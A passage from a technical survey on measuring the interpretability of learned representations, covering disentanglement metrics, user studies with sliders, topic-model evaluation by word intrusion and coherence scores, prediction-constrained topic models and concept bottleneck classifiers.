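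The DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe the calculation. A program trains a second model, called a probe, to predict the true factors from the representation. It then records R_ij, the relative importance of dimension i for predicting factor j, scaled so that each column of R adds up to 1. Dividing row i by its sum gives shares P_ij, and the disentanglement of dimension i is

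D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij.

D_i is 1 if dimension i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is the average of the D_i, weighted by each row's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, so it is 1 if each factor depends on a single dimension. Informativeness measures how accurately the probe predicts the factors. Ross and colleagues use D, and "DCI score" below means D.

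Suppose horror and comedy are independent and each applies to half of all films. Each of the four representations below has two dimensions and determines both genres exactly. The information columns give the bits in the first and second dimensions.

| First dimension | Second dimension | Information about horror | Information about comedy | MIG | DCI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | Comedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
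| Horror + comedy | Horror − comedy | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Horror | Exactly one of the two | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Horror + 2 × comedy | Random noise | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second representation is a rotation of the first, and both scores fall to zero even though no information is lost. In the third, predicting comedy requires both dimensions. If the probe relies on them equally, the rows of R are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). The first row has shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so D₁ is 0.08, while D₂ is 1. Weighting D₁ by 0.75 and D₂ by 0.25 gives a score of 0.31.

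The last representation encodes both genres as one number from 0 to 3. Its MIG is perfect because the second dimension is useless, but its DCI score is zero because the first dimension mixes the genres. *FAVAE* (2019), a paper on sequences, reports this problem with simulated reaching movements and excludes such cases from its comparison. A low MIG is ambiguous too, because the score also approaches zero when the dimensions hold little information about anything, according to *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026).

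Eastwood and colleagues prove that if all three DCI scores are 1, the probe is linear, and there are as many dimensions as factors, then the representation equals the true factors apart from order, sign and scale. But computing these scores requires knowing the true factors, which usually means that the data are artificial.

### Traversals and exemplars

For real data, researchers usually show pictures. In a latent traversal, they change one dimension of a single example in equal steps, hold the others fixed, and show the decoded images in a row. Exemplars are separate examples grouped by their value on one dimension, such as low, medium and high. Chen and colleagues use traversals to compare models of face photographs, although they also describe the field's qualitative evaluations as weak.

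Both methods show one dimension at a time. With a neural decoder, the effect of changing one dimension can depend on the values of all the others, so a dimension that clearly turns the face in one row of images may do something different to another face.

### The interactive reconstruction task

Each question in the study by Ross and colleagues starts with two sets of factor values drawn from held-out data. The decoder turns one into a starting image and the other into a target, and both stay on the screen. The participant has a slider for each continuous dimension and a row of unlabelled buttons for each discrete one. Changing a control updates the starting image at once, and the question ends when that image is close enough to the target. Because the decoder produced the target, some setting of the controls always reproduces it exactly, even if the model reconstructs real images badly.

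The screen shows how close the two images are as a percentage. For handwritten digits, this is the number of white pixels the images share, divided by the number that are white in either image. Two digits with 100 white pixels each must share 86 of them to reach the required 75%. The artificial data sets use other measures and require 90%. Participants may skip a question after trying for 30 seconds, or 45 seconds for the digits.

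The completion rate is the share of questions that people solve. The program also records the time taken and how far the sliders move. The error AUC adds up the squared difference between image and target over the attempt, so it is large for someone who spends a long time far from the target. Participants rate each model's difficulty from 1 to 7.

A person can solve a question without understanding the dimensions, by nudging each slider and watching the percentage. Ross and colleagues expected that people who understood the dimensions would be faster and more reliable, and that using the sliders would teach people what the sliders mean, if they mean anything. Research in psychology suggests that people find interacting parts harder to understand when each part is explained separately, so the task shows all the dimensions together. In many earlier tests, the explanation and the question were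 in different parts of the screen, and participants could guess an answer without looking at the explanation. Here they have to manipulate the model itself. Having volunteers do a simplified task instead of a real job is the middle level of evaluation in the scheme of Doshi-Velez (also an author of this study) and Kim.

### Results on artificial data

To find out whether the task measures understanding, Ross and colleagues needed models that they could rank in advance. They used two artificial data sets with five known factors each. dSprites contains small black-and-white images of a shape that varies in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines contains curves of 64 points, generated by

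x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅),

so the factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase.

The true-factor model has one control for each of these factors. The other two models, a variational autoencoder and a plain autoencoder, each have five dimensions. The plain autoencoder also encodes and decodes, but it has no prior to regularise its factors. Ross and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They assigned 15 people to each combination of data set and task, 90 in total. Each person tried all three models in random order. The table shows the results for interactive reconstruction.

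| Data | Model | MIG | DCI score | Completed | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.09 | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.15 | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

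The completion rates are in the expected order on both data sets. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they set a strict significance threshold of p = 0.00011. The p-values for the differences in completion rate between the autoencoder and the true factors are well below this threshold, but those for the VAE's differences from the other two models are not below it. Other measures are less consistent. On Sinelines, for example, people took 53 seconds per question with the VAE and 70 seconds with the true factors.

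The VAE has the same DCI score on both data sets, but people rated it much harder on dSprites, even though they found the two true-factor models about equally hard. Ross and colleagues suggest this is because the VAE for Sinelines has separate sliders for slope and height, while two of the sliders in the dSprites version move the shape along diagonal, curved paths. Those paths confused one of the three people who talked through the task in a pilot study. The DCI score measures how much the dimensions mix the factors, but some mixtures are harder for people to use than others.

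Even with the true factors, people failed to solve a quarter of the dSprites questions. The time limit and the required match also affect the completion rate, so the rate is mainly useful for comparing models on the same data.

### Why guessing one dimension failed

Ross and colleagues also ran a simpler test based on earlier studies. The participant sees one image or curve and guesses whether a hidden dimension is low, medium or high, using either exemplars or traversals for that dimension. Random guessing is correct 33% of the time.

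| Data and explanation | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, exemplars | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| dSprites, traversals | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| Sinelines, exemplars | 81% | 67% | 65% |

None of these differences passes the significance threshold, and on Sinelines the autoencoder appears to be the most interpretable model. Asking people directly didn't help, since with the dSprites exemplars, average agreement with the statement "The dial makes sense" was 3.9 out of 5 for the autoencoder and 3.8 for the true factors.

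In the pilot interviews, participants said they matched pictures by eye and didn't try to work out what the dimension meant. The autoencoder's high and low curves on Sinelines varied so little that matching was sometimes trivial. The true factors could be too hard to match. Phase is an angle, so its low examples (about 4° to 18°) look almost the same as its high ones (about 342° to 356°). A change in frequency is also nearly invisible when the amplitude is small. People can't raise the amplitude in fixed pictures to see what frequency does, as they could with all five sliders.

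The layout of the pictures mattered too. People struggled to see changes in horizontal position when the traversal also ran from left to right, but they answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly.

These results are a reason to distrust tests that show one factor at a time. But Ross and colleagues designed the simpler task to violate the principles behind their own task, and it might have ranked the models correctly if none of its factors had been angles.

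### Handwritten digits

Nobody knows the true factors of handwritten digits, so the MIG and the DCI score don't apply to them. Ross and colleagues tested five kinds of model on these images, starting with the autoencoder and VAE. The third is the β-TCVAE that Chen and colleagues introduced, which adds a penalty to the VAE's training loss:

(β − 1) × KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × …).

The divergence, called the total correlation, is zero when the dimensions are statistically independent. The fourth model, InfoGAN, trains a generator to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. It also trains the generator to make certain factors, including a discrete one, easy to infer from the image. The fifth is a semi-supervised β-TCVAE with an extra discrete factor for the digit. It is given the correct digit for each image during training, so the continuous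 dimensions only have to represent the handwriting.

Each of the 105 participants used one model and answered seven questions. In the table, reconstruction error is the model's own error on unseen digits.

| Model | Dimensions | Reconstruction error | Completed | Difficulty (1–7) | Error AUC (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 15.5 | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 5 | 16.2 | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 |
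| InfoGAN | 5 | – | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 25.4 | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Semi-supervised | 5 + digit | 20.8 | 73% | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 7.2 | 35% | 5.3 | 47.8 |
| Semi-supervised | 10 + digit | 20.7 | 71% | 4.4 | 7.6 |

People did best with the semi-supervised model. At five dimensions, its advantage over the autoencoder passes the significance threshold for error AUC but not for completion rate (p = 0.0006). The comparison isn't quite equal, because the semi-supervised model has an extra control that immediately selects the right digit. All ten computer science students interviewed commented on how much this helped.

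Being discrete isn't enough to make a factor useful. InfoGAN learned a discrete factor without labels, but participants found that model about as difficult as the plain autoencoder. InfoGAN separates the digit from the handwriting imperfectly. People supplied the labels for the semi-supervised model, so its factor corresponds to an idea that every participant already had.

The more readable models reconstruct digits less accurately. At five dimensions, the semi-supervised model's error is about a third higher than the autoencoder's. At ten, it is nearly three times as high, because the autoencoder uses the extra dimensions and the semi-supervised model barely does. Students who used the ten-dimensional version mostly labelled four of its continuous dimensions with words such as "nothing" and "ignore", because the penalty had in effect switched them off. The stable completion rate (73% to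 71%) therefore doesn't show that people can handle ten meaningful sliders.

The students' labels are also useful evidence. Students wrote "number", "digit" or "class" for the discrete factor, and all five who used the smaller semi-supervised model described one of its sliders in terms of rotation or skew. No more than one student labelled any given dimension of the five-dimensional autoencoder. Similar names chosen independently by several people are better evidence than a name chosen by the person who trained the model, and collecting them doesn't require known factors. However, the researchers judged for themselves which labels agreed.

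The completion rates could also differ if people always search at random, because a random search succeeds more often when a model can draw fewer different images. The β-TCVAE's high reconstruction error suggests that it draws the narrowest range of digits, which may explain part of its advantage over the autoencoder. But people did better with the semi-supervised model than with the β-TCVAE, even though the semi-supervised model has a lower error. On Sinelines, the true-factor model had the highest completion rate even though it can draw every curve in the data set. People also improved from earlier to later questions most consistently with the true-factor and semi-supervised models, as we would expect if they were learning what the controls do.

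### Participants and the number of sliders

For the digits, Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions, partly because several people hadn't noticed the buttons. They kept 88% of participants for the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% for the ten-dimensional autoencoder. If we include the excluded people, the completion rate falls from 71% to about 62% for the semi-supervised model and from 35% to about 15% for the autoencoder. The exclusions therefore probably made the difference between the models look smaller than it was.

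The participants were crowd workers and students looking at shapes, curves and digits. A doctor examining the factors of a model of patient records would know far more about the data, but the factors would be more complicated. Choosing a measure of closeness for such records is also harder. Even for digits, eight of the ten students said the percentage didn't match their own sense of similarity.

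The number of sliders is a more serious limit. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) gave 138 people a similar task with generated photographs of faces and between 1 and 10 sliders. Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19% and reduced both accuracy and confidence. People also rated sliders as less interpretable when there were more of them, although the added sliders controlled less important directions of variation, which may have been harder to name. Preview images along each slider reduced the number of actions, but Dang and colleagues found no evidence that the previews made people faster or more accurate. They recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

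This is far below the thousands of factors in some recent models. Ross and colleagues suggest that even 100 dimensions may be too many for working memory, unless people only have to consider a few at a time. Sparse factors could make this possible. If each example has 10 active factors out of 5,000, a program could show only those active in the starting example or the target, at most 20. Twenty is still several times the recommended number, and hiding the rest would reveal part of the answer.

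### Human studies since 2025

Recent human studies often look at sparse autoencoders, which rebuild another network's representation from a few active features. These studies usually test one feature at a time, as does word intrusion, an older test for topic models in which people look for the word that doesn't belong. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students each spent about two hours looking at features of an image network and answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each feature was interpretable. Outside raters reduce the influence of the researchers' own hopes, but a "yes" doesn't show that the rater understood the feature correctly. In the study by Ross and colleagues, similar self-ratings didn't distinguish the true factors from the autoencoder's.

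Splitting the work among many people makes it possible to rate more factors. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) divided 1,059 dimensions of image models among 71 versions of an online survey, with 15 dimensions in each. Raters decided whether each dimension reflected meaning, visual appearance, both or neither. Their majority labels were most reliable for "neither" (0.77 when the researchers compared two halves of the raters) and much less reliable for appearance (0.49), meaning (0.43) and both (0.35).

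In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), 16 participants described a feature after seeing images that activate it, then predicted how strongly it would respond to new images. Most correctly identified the two features as "branches" and "water", but the participants' predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the real responses. A person can therefore name a feature correctly and still predict its behaviour only moderately well. Two features are too few to know how common this is.

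Human tests are slow, so researchers increasingly use them to check an automated judge that then scores the remaining features. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators checked the judge on 30 features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) avoids user studies by matching features to concepts that people have already marked in images, then tests the matches on pairs of artificial images that differ in exactly one attribute. It finds that using more features can make the responses match the changed attribute less well. Like the MIG and the DCI score, this method can only assess factors for which someone has supplied the right answer.

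*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies something closer to how a person might use thousands of features in practice. In two-hour video calls, participants explored a text classifier with an interactive tool that ranks and filters the classifier's features. They looked for features that accompany particular predictions or mistakes, so they could choose which to examine instead of learning them all.

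## Topic models and the word-intrusion test

People can judge a latent factor of text without sliders, because the factor can be a list of words. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. People usually name a topic by reading its most probable words. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the standard topic model, known as LDA.

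### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

Suppose a collection of film reviews has only two topics and four words.

| Word | Space topic | Horror topic |
|---|---|---|
| orbit | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| crew | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| scream | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| blood | 0.05 | 0.40 |

LDA assumes that each review arises in three steps:

1. Draw the review's topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1.
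2. For each word, draw a topic with probabilities θ.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's column.

If θ is 70% space and 30% horror, a five-word review might draw the topics space, space, horror, space, horror and the words "crew orbit blood crew scream". Only the words are visible, so a program has to infer the rest. In this review, the probability of "crew" is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.325. The space topic contributes 0.28 of that, so there is an 86% chance that the word came from the space topic. In a review that is 80% horror, the chance is 40%. The same word can therefore belong to different topics in different documents. An older kind of model gives each document a single topic, so it can't assign words in the same document to different topics.

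The model ignores word order, and the number of topics must be set in advance. Fitting it means estimating the table's columns and every document's θ from the words alone, usually with Gibbs sampling or a variational method.

The topic behind each word is discrete, but the proportions θ are real numbers and never exactly zero. A small Dirichlet parameter α makes them nearly sparse. With 50 topics and α = 0.1, two words from the same document share a topic 18% of the time on average, about as often as if the document used five or six topics equally. With α = 1, this falls to 4%.

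Blei and colleagues called their model's latent variables "topics" to help intuition. In a footnote, they say they claim no meaning for these variables beyond their use in representing probability distributions over words.

### Finding the intruder

For several years, researchers compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to unseen documents, and printed a few good topics as evidence of readability. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested readability with human participants.

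In the word-intrusion task, a program takes a topic's five most probable words and adds an intruder. The intruder has a low probability in this topic but a high one in another, so it doesn't stand out just by being rare. A participant sees the six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Most people quickly pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If the other five words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and a random guess is right one time in six. The score, called model precision, is the fraction of people who pick the intruder. One topic from the *New York Times* had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven out of eight people picked "taxis" instead of the actual intruder, so the topic's precision was at most one in eight.

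The topic-intrusion task tests whether the model gives documents the right topics. Participants see a document's title and opening sentences, along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics, and the fourth is an intruder with a low probability. For each answer, the score is

log θ(intruder) − log θ(topic chosen).

A correct answer scores 0. If the intruder's share of the document is 1% and someone picks a topic with a share of 20%, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or −3.0. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, but the article "Book" scored badly because it touches on history, science and commerce, and people disagreed with the model about which topics fit it.

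Chang and colleagues compared LDA with probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), an older method that fits separate topic proportions for every training document without a prior, and the correlated topic model, which lets topics occur together more or less often than chance. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper nouns because the task had required too much encyclopedic knowledge from early participants. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did each task.

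The correlated model had the best held-out likelihood in three of the six comparisons, all with 100 or 150 topics. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it gave the typical word a probability about 4% higher than LDA did. But people did worst on both tasks with its topics, and they usually did best on word intrusion with LDA's. Across the nine fitted models for each collection, average model precision tended to fall as likelihood rose. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model with more topics makes finer distinctions, which improve its predictions but are less useful to people.

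The result shows that likelihood can't substitute for a measure of readability, but it doesn't establish a general trade-off between the two, because it comes from only nine models with a narrow range of likelihoods. The task may also be unfair to the correlated model. Its topics are related, so an intruder from a related topic could fit in even if the other five words make sense together.

### Neural topic models

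Neural topic models replace parts of LDA with neural networks. ProdLDA, which Srivastava and Sutton introduced in 2017, is a variational autoencoder for word counts. Its encoder maps a document's counts to a normal distribution over vectors, and a softmax turns a sample from that distribution into topic proportions.

ProdLDA also combines topics differently from LDA, which averages their word probabilities. ProdLDA averages unrestricted word scores and then applies a softmax, which amounts to multiplying the topics' distributions together. If a review is half space and half horror, LDA gives "crew" a probability of 27.5%. Multiplying the two columns instead raises this to 36%, because "crew" is the only word with a moderate probability in both.

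The embedded topic model (Dieng, Ruiz and Blei, 2020) starts with word embeddings, which are vectors trained so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Each topic is a point t in the same space, and the probability of word w is

P(w | topic) = softmax(ρ_w · t),

where ρ_w is the word's vector and the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary. Words whose vectors point in the topic's direction get high probabilities, even if they are rare in the documents. A person still reads the topic as a list of its top words.

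### Coherence scores

Developers of these models rarely ran intrusion tests. They used an automatic score instead, usually normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For a pair of words i and j, it is

NPMI = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / (−log P(i, j)).

Here P(i) is the fraction of short stretches of text in a reference collection that contain word i, and P(i, j) is the fraction that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only occur together. A topic's coherence combines the scores of all pairs of its top words. In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that this kind of score correlated with human judgements, and researchers came to use it as the standard support for claims that a new model had better topics.

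That study used older models. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed superior coherence. None included a systematic human evaluation, and where the reference collection was relevant, only 28% of papers specified which one they used.

Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with the embedded topic model and D-VAE, an improved relative of ProdLDA. For each model, they tried 164 settings, kept the one with the highest NPMI, and fitted 50 topics to Wikipedia and 50 to the *New York Times*. They had at least 15 people judge each topic, having calculated that the eight used in earlier work were too few to detect realistic differences. Some participants did word intrusion, and others rated from 1 to 3 how related a topic's top ten words were.

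D-VAE clearly had the highest NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. On Wikipedia, the average NPMI of the top five words was 0.256 for D-VAE and 0.156 for LDA. The models differed much less in the human evaluations. All average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8, and people found between 70% and 80% of the intruders. People found more intruders in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher.

To find out how often NPMI would mislead a developer, they repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from the pool and treated them as competing models. When NPMI differed significantly between the sets, the human scores did not differ meaningfully 31% to 48% of the time, depending on the data and the task. The rate was still about 19% for the best combination of score and reference collection.

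This is partly because NPMI favours rare words. If two words each occur in 1% of passages, and half the passages with one also contain the other, their NPMI is 0.74. If they each occur in only 0.01% of passages, with the same overlap, it is 0.86. Participants said they knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and the embedded topic model, but in only about 70% for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic, "inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr 9mo nyse outst dec", is sensible for a newspaper that prints company results, and had an NPMI of 0.56, but its average rating was 1.6. A topic about Medicare, hospitals and uninsured patients had an NPMI of only 0.13, but 96% of people found its intruder.

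The human tests are also flawed, because their scores depend on what the participants know. An LDA topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker" describes property listings, but only 23% of people found its intruder, probably because "taxes" looks out of place to someone who hasn't seen the listings. D-VAE's human scores rose considerably once Hoyle and colleagues removed answers from people who didn't know the words. A financial analyst and a crowd worker could reasonably disagree about which model is more readable, so the participants should resemble the intended users.

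### Whether the topics come back

People mostly use topic models to find categories for a collection of documents. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues sampled studies from outside computer science and found that 94% of those that applied topic models to text did so for this purpose. Researchers who sort documents by hand check whether the same person would produce the same categories again and whether different people agree. The paper applies both checks to topic models.

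For the first check, a program fits a model several times with different settings, matches topics one to one between each pair of runs, and measures how much their ranked word lists differ, giving most weight to the top of each list. For the second, it groups the documents by their most probable topic and compares the groups with categories people had assigned. On two English data sets, LDA fitted by Gibbs sampling did better on both checks than four neural models.

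For a Wikipedia topic about storms, LDA's two most different runs shared nine of their top ten words. D-VAE's list began with "tropical", "mph" and "storm" in one run and with "dvorak", "southwestward" and "depressions" in another. Both lists are about weather, but a researcher might give them different names. None of 35 recent papers on neural topic models had compared models on this kind of stability. Combining the topics from several runs improved both stability and agreement with human categories.

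### Topics made of language-model features

A list of words describes a style or an argument poorly. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) replaces words with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's representations. Another language model writes a short description of each feature.

A feature has a strength at every token (a word or part of a word), but LDA needs counts, so Zheng and colleagues count the tokens where a feature's strength exceeds the 80th percentile of its non-zero values. A feature that passes this threshold on 6 of a poem's 200 tokens gets a count of 6 for that poem. A language model also removes features that look spurious or merely grammatical. The simplest version then runs ordinary LDA on the counts, with features in place of words.

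A second version adapts the embedded topic model. Each topic is a vector in the language model's representation space, and the sparse autoencoder's encoder weights map each topic vector to a probability for every feature. Feature counts follow a binomial distribution because a feature can pass its threshold at most once per token.

People interpret a topic by reading descriptions of its strongest features or a one-sentence summary of them. For Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America", ordinary LDA found a religious topic and two broad poetic ones. The feature-based version found a religious topic, a historical and civic one, and one about race and cultural identity. Zheng and colleagues report topics at least as coherent as those of older models across eight data sets.

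In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) define a continuous version of LDA for embeddings and show that training a sparse autoencoder amounts to finding the most probable settings of that model. Their method trains the autoencoder once, finds which words go with each feature in a new collection, and merges the features into as many topics as the user wants. They conclude that features are components of a theme rather than directions for steering a model. Zheng and colleagues, however, report successful steering by adding a topic's vector while a language model generates text. Both results can hold if combining features works better for steering than using a single one.

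### Language models as judges

Word-based coherence scores can't compare a list of words with a list of sentences. Zheng and colleagues instead use a language model to pick which of two topics better describes a document, and it consistently picks the feature-based topics. A language model also wrote the feature descriptions, so the judging model may be biased towards familiar phrasing. They propose summarising every model's topics in one sentence, which removes some of this advantage, but a fluent description could still be wrong.

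Other researchers give the tests to a language model instead of people. *S2WTM* (2025), which introduces another neural topic model, had GPT-4 rate topics from 1 to 3 and look for intruders in three rounds per topic. Its model scored highest on both tests. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) argues for combining such judgements of topic words with checks against the documents themselves.

A language model can probably interpret "otc" and "qtr", which crowd workers may not recognise, but a good score from it doesn't show that the intended reader would understand the topic. NPMI scores also matched human judgments on the models where researchers first checked them, and developers then relied on NPMI for models that produced different kinds of topics. Developers could likewise rely on automated judges where their agreement with people hasn't been checked, particularly for specialised text.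 *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely, if ever, run word-intrusion tests on specialised collections, partly because annotators are expensive. It also introduces a human test of whether topics are distinct, which word intrusion doesn't measure directly.

### Making topics useful for a prediction

Topics that describe documents well may leave out information needed for a particular prediction. A model of medical records could use its topics to describe diabetes and heart disease when a doctor wants to know which antidepressant will work. Supervised LDA addresses this by adding the label y to the model as another variable that the topics generate, then maximising the joint likelihood of words and labels.

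The label barely changes the topics, because a document has many words and only one label. Suppose a review has 200 words with an average log probability of −7, for a total of −1,400. Guessing a yes-or-no label at random adds −0.69 to that total. Predicting the label perfectly instead would raise the total by 0.69, as much as making each word 0.35% more probable, so training can usually raise the total more by fitting the words.

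Counting the label many times doesn't reliably solve this. *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* (Hughes, Weiner and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the problem using a model with two bell-shaped clusters and six points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, where 2, 4 and 5 have positive labels. With heavily repeated labels, training puts the positive points in one cluster and the negative points in the other, which explains the labels perfectly as long as they are visible. But the clusters overlap almost completely, so without the labels the model gets two points wrong. A narrow cluster around 4 and 5, with a broad one for everything else, gets only one wrong. Repeating the labels can't lead training to this solution, because the training objective still doesn't measure how well the model predicts a label from the position alone.

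Prediction-constrained training does ask for this. It minimises

−Σ log p(x_d) + R, subject to −Σ log p(y_d | x_d) ≤ L,

where x_d holds document d's words, y_d is its label, R is a penalty on the parameters, and L is the largest prediction loss the user will accept. In practice, a program minimises

−Σ log p(x_d) − λ Σ log p(y_d | x_d) + R.

Each λ corresponds to some limit L, and λ = 1 gives the ordinary joint likelihood. The number of words in a typical document is a reasonable first guess for λ. For topic models, the program computes each document's topic proportions from its words alone, both during and after training, and sends gradients back through that calculation. Hughes and colleagues had earlier tried a neural encoder for this step, but its predictions were generally worse.

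An artificial task shows how the constraint changes the topics. Small images of letters served as documents, and each label indicated whether the image contained a vowel. With only ten topics for 26 letters and four backgrounds, unsupervised LDA mostly described the more numerous consonants. The constrained model learned topics that separated E from F and I from J when λ = 100, and its error rate was low, but the labels had little effect when λ = 10.

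### Accuracy and topic quality

The next table gives the average AUC on two real tasks. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The restaurant task uses a restaurant's Yelp reviews to predict seven attributes, such as whether it delivers. The medical task uses the records of 64,431 patients to predict which of ten antidepressants will succeed. BP-sLDA trains topics only to predict labels, regardless of how well they explain the words.

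| Model | Restaurants | Antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, then a classifier | 0.867 | 0.599 |
| Prediction-constrained LDA | 0.879 | 0.635 |
| BP-sLDA | 0.885 | 0.630 |
| Logistic regression on all words or codes | 0.896 | 0.592 |

The constrained model uses λ = 1,000 for restaurants and λ = 100 for antidepressants. It is less accurate than logistic regression on restaurants but more accurate on nine of the ten drugs. This fits the earlier account of estimation error, since a hundred topics may be easier to learn from than a long list of rare medical codes. All the antidepressant scores are low, though. None of the models is a deep network, so the table can't show how much accuracy topics lose compared with a deep network. Training also needed many random restarts, and even the best of ten runs sometimes ended in a poor solution.

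BP-sLDA predicts the words much worse than the constrained model does. On the restaurant reviews with 100 topics, its held-out loss was more than 0.4 higher per word, so it gave the typical word a probability at least a third lower. But *Reading Tea Leaves* had already shown that a better likelihood doesn't guarantee more readable topics.

Hughes and colleagues therefore also looked at the topics most predictive of success and failure for the drug bupropion. The constrained model's topic for success contained mainly codes for migraine and migraine drugs, and its topic for failure was mostly about male fertility. BP-sLDA's topics mixed unrelated items, such as a shoulder muscle, a cyst and a vaccination, and a clinical collaborator confirmed that they made little medical sense. This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers only two topics per model for one drug, and the collaborator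 was not choosing blindly between intruders and real codes. Doctors could take a word-intrusion test on all 100 topics, but a migraine topic that passed could still predict poorly whether bupropion works.

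## Named concepts with a residual pathway in image classifiers

People usually name topics and other latent factors after training, and the names may not fit. For a concept bottleneck model, people first choose a list of named concepts, such as "has a red wing patch", and mark which ones apply to each training image. The network learns to predict these concepts, then predicts the class from the concepts alone. Such models had existed since at least 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) rebuilt them with deep networks and studied what happens when a person corrects a concept.

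### From image to concepts to class

An invented classifier uses three concepts to distinguish three species. For each species, it multiplies each concept's predicted probability by the concept's weight for that species, shown below, and adds the results. A softmax then turns the totals into class probabilities.

| Concept | Red-winged blackbird | Brewer's blackbird | Crow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black body | +1 | +2 | +2 |
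| Red wing patch | +4 | −2 | −3 |
| Pale eye | −1 | +3 | −1 |

A photograph shows a red-winged blackbird with its wing patch in shadow. The network gives "black body" a probability of 0.95, "red wing patch" 0.20 and "pale eye" 0.30. The totals are 1.45 for the red-winged blackbird, 2.40 for Brewer's blackbird and 1.00 for the third class, so the model gives Brewer's blackbird 61% and the correct species only 24%. A person who notices the patch can intervene by setting "red wing patch" to 1. The totals become 4.65, 0.80 and −1.40, and the probability of red-winged blackbird rises to 98%.

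Training uses two losses. The concept loss adds up −log(probability of the correct value) over the concepts, which for this photograph gives 0.05 + 1.61 + 0.36 = 2.02. The task loss is −log(probability of the correct species), or 1.44. Joint training minimises

task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for birds. At that setting, the concepts contribute only 0.02 to this photograph's total of 1.46.

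They also tried two other training methods. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then fits the class predictor to its outputs. Independent training fits the class predictor to the true concept values, so it receives predicted values only after training.

### Accuracy in 2020

The bird data set, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The other task was to grade arthritis severity in 36,369 knee X-rays, using 10 concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs. The X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

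| Model | X-ray error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network, and the sequential model matched it with about a quarter of the data. On birds, the joint model was 2.4 points less accurate than the standard network, and the other bottleneck models were more than 6 points less accurate. The joint model may have done better than the other two because joint training can change the concept values to help predict the species.

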